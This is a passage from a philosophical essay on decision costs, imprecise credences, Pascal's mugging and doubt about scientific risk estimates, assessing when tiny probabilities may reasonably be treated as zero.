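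An early draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly 2001), sets out a model of this kind. A consumer with wealth W knows that she could suffer a loss L, but doesn't know its probability p or the price of insurance. Insurers do know p, and for each dollar of cover they charge p × (1 + λ), where λ is a mark-up for their costs and profit. If p is 1 in 1,000 and λ is 0.3, then $100,000 of cover costs $130. The consumer can find out both the probability and the prices by paying a fixed search cost S. She has three options:

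- Ignore insurance, and neither search nor buy.
- Search, and then decide whether to buy and how much.
- Buy at once from whichever insurer she happens to contact, at whatever price it charges.

If she ignores insurance, her expected utility is p × U(W − L) + (1 − p) × U(W), averaged over the values of p that she thinks possible. To value a search, she works out how much cover she would buy at each combination of probability and price she might discover, and what her expected utility would be after paying S. She then averages these utilities, weighting each by how likely she thinks that combination is. She searches only if this average is higher than the expected utility of both other options.

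Below some probability, the expected gain from searching is smaller than S, so she ignores the risk. She is also more likely to ignore it if she suspects insurance is overpriced.

A simpler rule, which is an illustration and not part of their model, makes it easier to see what such a threshold depends on. Suppose someone is doing nothing about a possible loss L and wonders whether to look into it. Her rough estimate of its probability is p, looking into it would cost c, and she could prevent a share r of the expected loss if she acted. The best that can happen is that she discovers a free precaution, which would be worth p × r × L to her on average. So looking into the risk isn't worthwhile if p × r × L is less than c, or in other words if

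p < c / (rL).

Suppose an afternoon's research costs her $50, the possible loss is $100,000, and she could prevent half of it. Then rL is $50,000 and the threshold is 50/50,000, or 1 in 1,000.

Her estimate p already allows for the possibility that the research will reveal a much higher probability than she expected. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that her house stands on unstable ground. She has a 1 in 20 chance of losing $100,000 if it does, and no chance otherwise. Overall, p is 1 in 2,000, and the research is worth at most $25 to her.

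A probability above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the research is worthwhile, because precautions usually cost something. Suppose the chance of unstable ground is 3% and strengthening the house costs $1,000. Then p is 1.5 in 1,000, which is above the threshold. If she learns that the ground is unstable, strengthening the house reduces her expected loss by $2,500, for a net gain of $1,500. But a 3% chance of that gain is worth only $45, less than the $50 the research costs.

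A probability below the threshold also doesn't always justify doing nothing. The third option in Kunreuther and Pauly's model, buying without searching, is best when the consumer expects mark-ups to be low and to vary little between insurers. Similarly, if a $10 device would halve a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $100,000, it is worth $25 on average, and she should buy it without research. Someone who treated the probability as zero would refuse it. So decision costs can justify not studying a risk without justifying rounding its probability down to zero. They justify rounding down only if doing nothing is also sensible on the rough estimate she already has.

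### Why higher stakes mean a lower threshold

The threshold, c/(rL), falls as the loss L rises. With c at $50 and r at one half, it changes as follows:

| Possible loss | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is therefore right for someone who could lose $1 million, too low for someone who could lose $100,000 and far too high for someone who could lose $1 billion. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would be right for a loss of about $200 quadrillion, more than a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year.

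A fixed threshold would make sense if the cost of investigating a risk always rose in proportion to the stakes. A $50 million study of a possible $100 billion loss, half of it preventable, gives the same threshold of 1 in 1,000 as the afternoon's research. Larger risks are often harder to study, but there is no reason to expect the cost to rise in exact proportion to the stakes. Finding out whether a street floods, for example, takes about as long for a large house as for a small one.

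A fixed threshold may be easier to defend for private decisions. A person can't lose more money than she has, so a threshold suited to that loss will be cautious enough for all smaller financial losses. An institution deciding for a whole population faces a much larger maximum loss, and may also have ways of thinking that take less effort, so the formula can give it a very different threshold.

The probability in the formula also has to cover the whole period for which the answer would be useful. A 1 in 5,000 annual chance of a loss is below the threshold for an afternoon's research that will be out of date within a year. If the owner could use the same research for 25 years, the relevant probability is about 1 in 200, well above the threshold.

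Decision costs do not help much against Pascal's mugger. Suppose Pascal's decision cost for considering the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is a tenth of one such day. With r equal to 1, his threshold is 0.1 divided by 1,000 quadrillion, or 1 in 10 quintillion. In Bostrom's dialogue he gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, which is a thousand times higher, so he should consider the offer. If his decision cost were a whole year of his life, the mugger would only have to promise more. By the end of the dialogue, Pascal has already multiplied the two numbers, so ignoring the offer would save him hardly any thinking.

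Refusing to listen to anyone who makes such promises is sensible for most people, because those who listen will attract more muggers. But the harm from extra muggers is finite, so if Pascal sets no limit on the value of happy days, a large enough promise will still outweigh it. To justify keeping his wallet however large the promise, he needs some other reason, such as a limit on value or a doubt that his evidence supports any particular tiny probability.

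### The cost of choosing a shortcut

Using c/(rL) also takes effort. Someone has to estimate the probability, the loss, the share of it she could prevent and the cost of looking further. She might then wonder whether these estimates are good enough or worth improving first.

Adler sees a serious problem with justifying a shortcut by its results. Suppose an official can choose a policy either by a full analysis or by a quick method that ignores unlikely outcomes. She wants to use whichever method has the higher expected value after accounting for the time and effort it takes. To find the expected value of the full analysis, she has to know which policy it would lead her to choose, and she can learn that only by doing the analysis. Comparing the two methods therefore takes more effort than the full analysis she hoped to avoid.

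He imagines giving the official an adviser who can reason without limit but will tell her only which method to use. The adviser should answer by calculating everything. But it would be irrational for the official to do the same, because she would then have done all the thinking that the quick method could have saved her.

The same thing happens when she chooses a simplified model. She should presumably use the one that leads to the best decisions, but she needs another simplified model to judge which one that is, and she then has to justify using that model too, which leads to a regress.

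Adler concludes that value-of-information analysis, the standard way to decide whether a study is worth paying for, has nothing to offer when the thinking itself takes too long. The analyst lists the study's possible results and works out the best policy for each. She then compares the average value of those policies, minus the cost of the study, with the value of the best policy she could choose now. This works well when experiments are expensive and calculation is quick. But if there are ten possible results, she has to evaluate every policy ten times, and once more for the case in which she does no study. If each round takes 100 days, deciding whether to do the study takes 1,100 days.

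His objection also applies to Kunreuther and Pauly's consumer. She pays S for information, but the model assumes that working out whether to search takes no effort. If she considers ten possible probabilities and ten possible prices, she has to find the best amount of cover for each of a hundred combinations before she can decide whether to search. The model therefore explains well why a person who thinks without effort might not look into a rare loss, but it doesn't yet explain how a person who finds thinking difficult should decide.

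### Stopping the regress

The regress is less troubling when the answer isn't close. Suppose the possible loss is still $100,000, half of it preventable, but the probability seems to be about 1 in 10 million. Research costing $50 would then be worth at most half a cent. Even if her estimate of the probability were a thousand times too low, the research would be worth at most $5. No plausible correction would change the result, so she doesn't need further analysis. Close cases remain difficult, but if she is right that a case is close, choosing the wrong method will cost her fairly little on average.

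Adler's argument also assumes that the official must know what the full analysis would recommend before she can judge its value. She might instead be uncertain about its result, as she is about other things she hasn't yet found out. Hacking discusses Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), an essay first published in the 1960s.

Suppose the bettor, unlike an ideal reasoner, may be unsure of the digit until she computes it. If the bet pays $20 for naming the digit correctly, a guess is worth $2, because it has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. Computing the digit makes her certain of $20, so she should be willing to pay up to $18 for the computation. She can work this out in a few seconds, without knowing the digit. Treating a calculation as a kind of experiment therefore lets her find out what it is worth without finishing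 it first.

This seems to me the best theoretical reply, but it works neatly for π because the ten digits are equally likely as far as the bettor knows. An official about to analyse a new technology has no such list of equally likely recommendations, so she has to guess how likely the full analysis is to change her mind and how much would depend on that change.

She can base the guess on earlier cases. Suppose an agency has fully analyzed 100 hazards, at $20,000 each, and wants to know whether a $1,000 test would have done as well. It applies the test to the old files. Using the test, the agency would have dismissed 90 of the hazards and fully analyzed only the other ten, at a total cost of $300,000 instead of $2 million. Two of the dismissals would have been mistakes, costing $200,000 each. The test would have saved $1.7 million in analysis and lost $400,000 through mistakes, so the agency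 has good reason to adopt it, even though nobody has shown that it is the best possible test.

A record of this kind is much less helpful about rare catastrophes. Suppose one dismissed hazard in 10,000 leads to a loss of $1 billion. This adds an average of $100,000 to the cost of each dismissal, far more than the test saves. But an agency that checks 100 dismissals has a 99% chance of finding no such case, and will probably conclude that the test works very well. Past results are useful for tuning a rule to avoid common mistakes of moderate size, but the mistakes that matter most when one ignores small probabilities are rare and very large.

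Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, defend shortcuts in a different way. They start from the fact that even ordinary decisions may have large effects on the distant future, usually ones nobody can predict. If people had to take all these effects into account, they might be unable to decide anything, or might have to spend an unreasonable amount of time on every choice. Thorstad and Mogensen reply by distinguishing substantive rationality, which roughly concerns whether an agent made the right choice, from procedural rationality, which roughly concerns whether she chose in a sensible way. They argue that shortcuts which simplify or ignore long-term effects are often rational responses to the problems people face, and that features of the problem help determine when.

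The essay *Inquiry under bounds* makes a stronger claim, that rationality requires people to use simple shortcuts in many but not all circumstances. On this approach, a person can reason well by using a good procedure even if she has never calculated that it is good. Most people who can add, for example, have never proved that their method works. This makes the regress much less of a problem, because the official doesn't have to prove that a shortcut is justified each time she uses it.

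But someone still has to work out which procedures are good. The forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why a strategy that copes well with surprises in local matters should cope equally well when the distant future is at stake. The agency's record of 100 hazards raises the same difficulty, which seems hard to resolve. It matters less for the everyday decisions that Thorstad and Mogensen have in mind. Someone choosing a route to work can reasonably ignore the next million years, but a foundation that exists to protect the distant future can't, because its decisions are about that future.

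The regress therefore makes it hard to show that any threshold is the best one, but people can still have good reasons for using one. Adler thinks it plausible that some thresholds are justified, and objects only that nobody has a reliable method for telling which ones are.

### Adding up what one ignores

One safeguard that takes little effort is to estimate the total probability and total value of the outcomes the threshold leaves out. Adler warns that a rule can go badly wrong if the ignored outcomes have a substantial combined probability and tend to be better or worse than the others.

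The shortcut's error is easy to calculate. Let q be the combined probability of everything ignored under some option, V(ignored) the option's expected value if one of the ignored possibilities turns out to be true, and V(kept) its expected value otherwise. The full expected value is q × V(ignored) + (1 − q) × V(kept), while the shortcut uses only V(kept), so the error is q × (V(ignored) − V(kept)). It is small if q is small enough, or if the ignored possibilities are on average about as good as the rest.

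Suppose a regulator uses only the models of a chemical that most experts accept, and these predict 2 deaths a year. She ignores 20 minority models, each with a 1 in 200 chance of being right, so there is a 10% chance that one of them is right. If their predictions are scattered around 2 deaths, ignoring them makes little difference. But if they all predict 50 deaths, then even though each model seemed unimportant on its own, the full estimate is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 2, or 6.8 deaths, more than three times hers.

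An error of this size need not change the regulator's decision. If it affects every option equally, the ranking stays the same. The regulator should worry when the ignored possibilities favour a lower-ranked option by more than the margin between it and the top one.

The total can also show that a precaution is worthwhile when none of the separate risks is worth studying. Suppose a household faces 200 unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of costing it $100,000. With the earlier figures, each hazard is below the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Examining all of them at $50 each would cost $10,000 and prevent losses of at most $5,000 on average, so the household is right not to examine them individually. But it should not treat the total expected loss of $10,000 as zero. If a single $1,000 precaution would halve all the risks, the household should take it.

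Kunreuther and Pauly recommend something similar for insurance. A homeowner who ignores floods, earthquakes and storms separately may pay attention to a single policy that covers all of them, because their combined probability is above her threshold. In the 1930s, American insurers began to offer an extension to fire insurance that covered several other dangers. Few people bought it at first, but after a hurricane struck New England in 1938, many people wanted it and many banks required it for a mortgage. The coverage is now part of the standard homeowner's policy.

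The check requires only a rough estimate for the ignored possibilities as a group, since examining each one would defeat the purpose of ignoring them. An agency could ask how often something it had left out upset its past decisions, or could study a random sample of the risks it dismissed. As already mentioned, these methods will probably miss a single very rare and very large loss, so the estimate should cover the value of what is ignored as well as its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion adds almost nothing to the total probability, but it adds $100,000 to the expected loss.

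The check can't justify ignoring the mugger either. The mugger's promise has a negligible probability, but if Pascal accepts the dialogue's figures, it will dominate the total value of everything he ignores, so the check only confirms that he is ignoring something valuable by his own estimates.

### When a dropped theory turns out to be true

Even if the total is tiny, it may grow. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) shows that someone who drops unlikely theories can go badly wrong when they later learn from new evidence. The paper is about beliefs, not the effort of thinking, but an analyst who drops unlikely models to save effort faces the same danger.

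The main example is an urn that holds 10¹⁵ balls. Someone chose the labels on the balls by flipping a fair coin until it landed heads. If that took one flip, all the balls except one are labelled A. If it took two, all except one are labelled B, and so on up to Y for 25 flips. The remaining ball in each of these cases is labelled Z. If it took 26 flips, every ball is labelled Z. If all 26 flips were tails, the process started again. So theory A, that nearly all the balls are labelled A, has a probability of about one half, and theory Z, that all of them are labelled Z, has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million.

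To save effort, an analyst drops theories X, Y and Z. Their combined probability is only about 1 in 10 million, so they easily pass the check on the total. She then draws a ball at random, and it is labelled Z. This was certain under theory Z but had only one chance in 10¹⁵ under every other theory. She should now be almost sure that theory Z is true, and the probability of theory A should fall to less than one in a million. But she has dropped theory Z, and the theories she kept all make the draw equally improbable, so she still gives theory A a probability of one half.

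In their other example, someone is 99.9999% sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere and gives a 1 in 10 million chance to its being a tetrahedron. Then every photograph and measurement from space shows a shape with four corners. If she has kept the tetrahedron among her theories, her confidence in the sphere falls to about 1 in 1,000. If she has dropped it, she is still 99.999% confident in the sphere.

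According to Fitelson and Thomason, a reasoner can safely leave out very improbable theories if at least one theory they keep makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if no theory they leave out does. The urn and tetrahedron examples fail both tests. The second test is especially hard to apply to theories nobody has thought of, because the reasoner would have to be certain that none of them would explain the evidence.

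Rounding down needn't lead to this mistake if one keeps the original estimate. But a regulator who has deleted a model from her analysis, or has never written down its probability, may have nothing to update. She can guard against this by recording what she ignores, along with a small probability for "none of the above". If, for example, people fall ill at doses where all the models she kept predict almost no illness, she should reconsider the models she dropped, and look for new ones, before she adjusts the ones she kept.

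## When the evidence cannot tell one tiny probability from another

A regulator who sets aside a small probability for "none of the above" has to decide how small to make it. One in a thousand and one in a billion may both look reasonable, and she may have no evidence that favours either. She could think about it for a year and still not know. Some philosophers believe that this kind of ignorance gives people a reason to round down that is separate from saving effort.

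### Too indefinite to act on

Monton, who argued that people with one life needn't care about long-run averages, also thinks that people's probabilities for remote possibilities are "amorphous". There are immensely many of these possibilities, and nobody can give each one a precise and well-considered probability. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he advises treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

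In her defence of rounding down, published by Rethink Priorities, Hayley Clatterbuck gives an example. A mugger promises someone $1 billion tomorrow in return for the $1 in her wallet, and she thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that he will pay. If she refuses, a second mugger might come along and offer $2 billion. Leaving aside the dollar itself, she should wait for the second mugger if there is more than a 1 in 2 billion chance that he will both turn up and pay. Hardly anyone could say whether that chance is nearer to 1 in a billion or 1 in 4 billion, but her decision depends on it. Monton thinks we should prefer life-changing decisions that we wouldn't question after a tiny adjustment to our probabilities.

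A probability can be tiny without being indefinite. Hájek and Jackson, in a chapter on Pascal's Wager, treat extremely low probabilities and imprecise ones as separate problems. The chance that a fair coin lands tails a hundred times in a row is exactly 1 in 2^100. If the reason for rounding down tiny probabilities is that they are indefinite, that reason doesn't apply to this one.

### Small chances and small credences

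Clatterbuck bases her defence on this difference. At a well-regulated casino, a roulette ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on 12 and an 18 in 38 chance of landing on red. These are objective chances, from a model of the wheel that the player has good reason to trust. At an unfamiliar casino, the player may think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to always land on black. Her probability for red is then ½ × 18/38 + ½ × 0, or about 24%. This number partly reflects her credence, or degree of belief, in each model of the wheel.

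A very small probability can be an objective chance or a credence. The St. Petersburg game has a small objective chance of reaching a hundredth flip. Pascal has a great many models of the world in which muggers lie and a few in which this one doesn't, and his tiny probability is his credence in those few. He has no model in which one mugger in 10 quadrillion has magical powers.

Clatterbuck leaves open whether anyone should ignore small objective chances, but one of her examples, from the philosopher Richard Chappell, makes it look like a bad idea. An asteroid is about to end all life on Earth, and a billion people could each fire a moderately expensive missile with an independent 1 in a billion chance of knocking it off course. If they all fire, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile succeeds. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, no one fires and everyone dies.

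Kaczmarek makes a similar distinction in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. He imagines a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In exchange for someone's pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would accept this offer but refuse one from a man who promised to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles is very improbable, but it fits the models of the world that he believes. The magic occurs only in models he scarcely believes, and he thinks people may ignore any outcome of that kind.

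Kaczmarek first tried to define such outcomes without using probability, by how far they would force someone to revise her model of the world. This failed because people are often unsure which model is right. Suppose a homemade device will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. Someone who gives each theory an even chance shouldn't switch it on, however absurd the disaster would seem to a believer in the rival theory. So Kaczmarek requires that the combined credence in all the models where the outcome occurs be tiny. This is still a probability threshold, but it applies to models instead of outcomes, and he doesn't say what the threshold should be.

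### Letting the evidence set the threshold

Clatterbuck answers that the evidence can set the threshold. She compares evidence to a set of rulers marked only in centimetres. Someone who measures a board with many of them may be sure it is between 10 and 11 cm wide, and fairly sure it is between 10.25 and 10.75, but can't tell whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, weather forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance but not 11% from 12%.

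Evidence about rare events often gives only a very rough idea of their probability. Suppose a kind of disaster has not happened in 1,000 years of records. If its annual chance were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no disasters in that time would be only about 1 in 23,000, so the records count heavily against that figure. But a record with no disasters would be 99.9% likely if the annual chance were 1 in a million, and only very slightly more likely if it were 1 in a billion. We therefore can't tell from the records which of these two figures is right, however much computing power we have.

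A good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can judge whether a remote catastrophe has a chance of 1 in a million or 1 in a billion. The draft essay *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox* points out that Philip Tetlock's research tested forecasters only on near-term events with probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%.

Clatterbuck thinks one may treat two probabilities as the same if the evidence can't distinguish them. This applies to 0.50001 and 0.5 as much as to 0.00001 and 0. Nicholas Smith's comparison with a carpenter's tolerance gave no reason for the tolerance to be one size rather than another, and Clatterbuck's view supplies one.

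She uses this idea to answer the charge that any threshold is arbitrary. Monton found his own by asking how much he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. He settled on $50, which is what the game is worth if only the first fifty flips count. Someone with different tastes would get a different threshold, and neither could show the other to be wrong. A threshold based on resolution depends on something outside the agent's tastes. It also avoids the odd idea that the principles of rational choice change at some particular probability. Maximising expected value can remain the right aim however small the probability, even though people lack the evidence to pursue it below a certain point.

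Clatterbuck admits that some arbitrariness remains. If someone is 75% confident that the second mugger's chance is above 1 in 2 billion, is she uncertain enough to round it down? A reader of the essay objected that the problem had only moved, because we now need a standard for when the evidence is too coarse, perhaps another for applying that standard, and eventually someone has to pick a number by intuition. The reader added that norms about evidence are norms too, so something normative still changes abruptly at the cut-off.

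Clatterbuck replied that she doubts any clear and simple theory can settle the matter. People with limited abilities have to weigh their own weaknesses, gaps in the evidence, the consequences of being wrong and their past record, and she expects the result to be vague and to vary with the context. She conceded that this was probably not a very satisfying answer. It is more satisfying if rounding down is a shortcut, because a shortcut can be a little arbitrary and still be acceptable, just as an engineer's safety margin is if it is about the right size. Someone who claims that rounding down is a law of ideal rationality can't defend the vagueness in this way.

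### Why zero?

It is harder to explain why someone with coarse evidence should round down to zero rather than up. Clatterbuck considers evidence that puts a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid between 0 and 1 in 900 million. Suppose the asteroid will otherwise kill 8 billion people, and the money for the missile could instead save one life for certain.

| Probability used | Expected lives saved by the missile | Better use of the money |
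|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The one certain life |
| 1 in 1.8 billion (middle of the range) | about 4.4 | The missile |
| 1 in 900 million (top of the range) | about 8.9 | The missile |

The evidence is the same in every row and doesn't favour the first. Rounding down can also lose more lives than rounding up. The government gives up 7.9 lives on average if it rounds down when the chance is really at the top of the range, compared with one if it rounds up when the missile has no chance at all.

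Clatterbuck thinks cases like this cast the most doubt on rounding down, and she calls dismissing the risk reckless. Her best reply draws on the philosopher Sarah Moss, who holds that someone with a range of reasonable probabilities may choose one to act on, and may choose differently in different situations. The government can therefore pick a probability near the top of its range, because underestimating the risk from the missile would be worse than overestimating it.

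The same reader had a sharper objection. An outcome doesn't become more likely because it would be terrible, so someone who raises their probability for that reason seems to be doing motivated reasoning. If they keep their beliefs the same and only decide how to act on their uncertainty, they are following a decision rule, much like an aversion to bets with unknown odds, and the defence isn't really about evidence. Clatterbuck allowed that a defence of such an aversion might be the same as her own.

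The reader seems to be right that coarse evidence explains only why the government has a range of probabilities. Choosing what to do given that range requires a further rule, which needs its own justification. Cibinel (2023) also argues that rounding down fails as a general theory of choice even if the threshold varies with context, because it still leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. That result is less damaging to rounding down as a shortcut, since a shortcut can fail in some cases and still be worth using.

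The imbalance between the two possible mistakes can't be the only consideration, because it is even greater in the mugger's case than in the missile's. If Pascal's probability range for the mugger also ran from 0 to 1 in 900 million, then at the top of the range the promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days would be worth about 1.1 billion days, while the wallet is worth one. If Pascal always guarded against the worse mistake, he would have to pay this mugger and every other mugger who made a big enough promise.

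Refusing every bet with unclear odds doesn't work either, because nearly everything a person could do, including nothing, has some improbable and poorly understood consequences. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that people have to work with them whenever inaction is just one of the options.

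### One danger, or many pulling both ways

The asteroid case is unusually simple because only one improbable event matters. Clatterbuck adds others. Perhaps there is a 1 in 5 billion chance that terrorists will steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth, and a 1 in 2 billion chance that humanity's future will contain so much suffering that it would be better for the asteroid to hit. The best choice now depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can estimate, and a mistake in any direction could be equally serious.

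This can make zero a much better choice. Suppose the chance that a new technology prevents a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people is between 0 and 1 in 900 million, and the chance that it causes one is in the same range. Its expected effect is between 8.9 lives saved and 8.9 lives lost. Ignoring both possibilities gives an expected effect of zero, the middle of that range. For the missile on its own, the range was 0 to 8.9 lives saved, so zero was at the bottom of the range.

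*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008) makes a related point about dropping a pencil. No one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but no one knows of any mechanism that would make dropping it more dangerous than holding on to it. The two therefore look equally dangerous, and the expected losses cancel. The mugger is arguably more like the pencil than the missile. If he has strange powers, he might reward Pascal for paying, but he might also punish him for it or reward people who refuse. His promise is some evidence that he would reward payment, so the balance may not be exact, and with stakes this large even a slight imbalance would matter.

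There is no such balance when one side has a definite mechanism, as with a missile aimed at an asteroid. Selective counting can also create a false balance or a false imbalance. Clatterbuck warns against counting the chance that a technology averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. A person who rounds down only the possibilities that count against her project makes her estimate worse.

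### When a tiny estimate may be wrong

So far the evidence has been too thin to give a precise probability. Sometimes scientists do produce one, and it is extremely small. Ord and his colleagues argue that people shouldn't take such a number at face value, because it is only the probability of the disaster if the scientists' argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

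P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, she puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 1 in a billion to her overall estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

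If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because of a reaction involving lithium-7 that their model left out, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

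The paper's main case comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists argued that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is more than a million times the risk they calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth and Moon having survived natural cosmic rays, but people could only have found themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

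*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano described the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider as below 10^−40. That is far below every threshold in this literature, including Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion. But someone who rounds it down to zero also has to be almost certain of the physics. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 2 trillion to keep the overall probability under Monton's threshold.

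Doubts about the argument behind an estimate of 1 in a billion push the estimate up, because almost any other figure is higher. For the same reason, doubts pull down an estimate very close to 100%. If the estimate were 40%, they could just as easily lower it as raise it.

The formula doesn't make the evidence any sharper, however. Nearly all of the final figure comes from the risk if the argument is flawed, and this is usually the hardest part to estimate. With the report's 1 in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the result varies as follows:

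| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

A reader who can't choose between these rows can't tell whether the risk is above Buffon's threshold or thousands of times below it. The report's figure doesn't give her a good reason to put the risk at 1 in a billion. A second argument would help more than a refinement of the first. If two arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the middle row falls to about 1 in 500 million. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider used a similar method. They argued that black holes would decay, that any that didn't decay couldn't shed their electric charge, and that stable neutral ones dangerous to the Earth would already have destroyed stars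 that astronomers can see.

Ord and his colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of 1 in a billion, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 1 in a million. The estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Pulling weak estimates towards a prior

Doubt about an estimate can also be a reason to discount a large claim. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that donors often err when they rely on explicit formulas for expected value, because many of the inputs are guesses. He argues that a donor should combine the result with a prior, which is her view, before she sees the calculation, of how good such projects usually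 are. The weaker the calculation, the closer she should stay to the prior.

In the simplest version, both the true values of projects and the errors in estimating them follow bell curves. If projects have an average value of m and a typical spread of s around it, and a calculation gives x with a typical error of e, then

adjusted value = (m × e² + x × s²) / (e² + s²).

Suppose that m and s are both 1 and that the typical error is as large as the estimate. A project with an estimated value of 2 then has an adjusted value of 1.2, one with an estimate of 10 has an adjusted value of 1.09, and one with an estimate of 1,000 has an adjusted value of 1.001. The adjusted value falls as the estimate rises in these examples, so a mugger would have a better chance of persuading a donor who reasons this way by promising less.

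The protection depends heavily on the prior. A bell curve with these numbers gives a project less than 1 chance in 10^200,000 of being worth over 1,000, and it is hard to see how anyone's evidence could justify that much confidence. If projects become rarer more gradually as their value rises, as fortunes do, the adjustment may just divide every big estimate by about the same number, and promising a larger payoff becomes effective again. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. Karnofsky doesn't offer a recipe for the adjustment, and *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* reports his view that proper adjustments are important but usually too difficult to formalise.

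Karnofsky lowers weak estimates while Ord and his colleagues raise them, but both corrections move the number towards what one would have believed without the calculation. The directions differ because the benefit in a claim of enormous benefit usually starts above that point, while the risk in a claim of near-perfect safety usually starts below it. Neither correction has a threshold or ends at zero. Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero can approximate Karnofsky's adjustment fairly well when someone promises vast benefits on little evidence, but doing so with a safety report worsens the error that Ord and his colleagues describe.

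### Limited minds or limited evidence

If a reasoner with unlimited computing power would not have indefinite probabilities, then they come from the limits of the reasoner's mind, and a policy for coping with them belongs to bounded rationality in the strict sense. If she would still have them, they come from limits in the evidence, and the policy might apply to ideal agents as well.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste would seem unreasonable, even with the help of computers and brain upgrades. Philosophers such as James Joyce and Isaac Levi conclude that unspecific evidence calls for a range of probabilities, say from 10% to 80%, no matter how clever the person evaluating it is.

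Elga disagrees, because he thinks no acceptable rule connects such ranges to choices. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. An agent who cares only about money will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, and she knows this in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a single probability for H never would, because she gains on average from Bet A if that probability is below 60% and from Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability satisfies at least one of these. But for someone whose range runs from 10% to 80%, each bet gains on average at some probabilities in the range and loses at others. If that permits her to refuse either bet, she could end up refusing both.

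She could avoid this by always using the middle of her range, 45%. Elga objects that she would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and if her evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is surely too vague for an exact price. If she instead narrowed her range each time she acted, choosing to wear a raincoat would have to make her more confident of rain. Elga thinks that planning to take Bet B after refusing Bet A would not help either, because when Bet B arrives, its possible winnings and losses are the same whatever she did earlier, and she cares about nothing else. He concludes that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities. Levi accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets, which Elga finds absurd.

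If Elga is right, indefinite probabilities are a limitation of the agents who have them, and ignoring them is at most a shortcut. His argument allows for such a shortcut, since he notes that it doesn't count against theories of how non-ideal agents should act on indefinite probabilities. But he doesn't claim that only one number is correct given the evidence. One perfectly rational agent might look at the bag and settle on 30%, and another on 70%. A sharp probability can also be very unstable. An ideal reasoner with records of a thousand quiet years might put the annual risk of disaster at exactly 1 in 40 million, then multiply it by a thousand after a single new discovery.

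If Joyce and Levi are right, even an ideal reasoner can have a range of probabilities, so coarse evidence isn't only a problem for limited minds. But it doesn't follow that she should round down to zero. In the asteroid example, her range would also run from zero to 1 in 900 million, and she would need the same further reason to choose between them.

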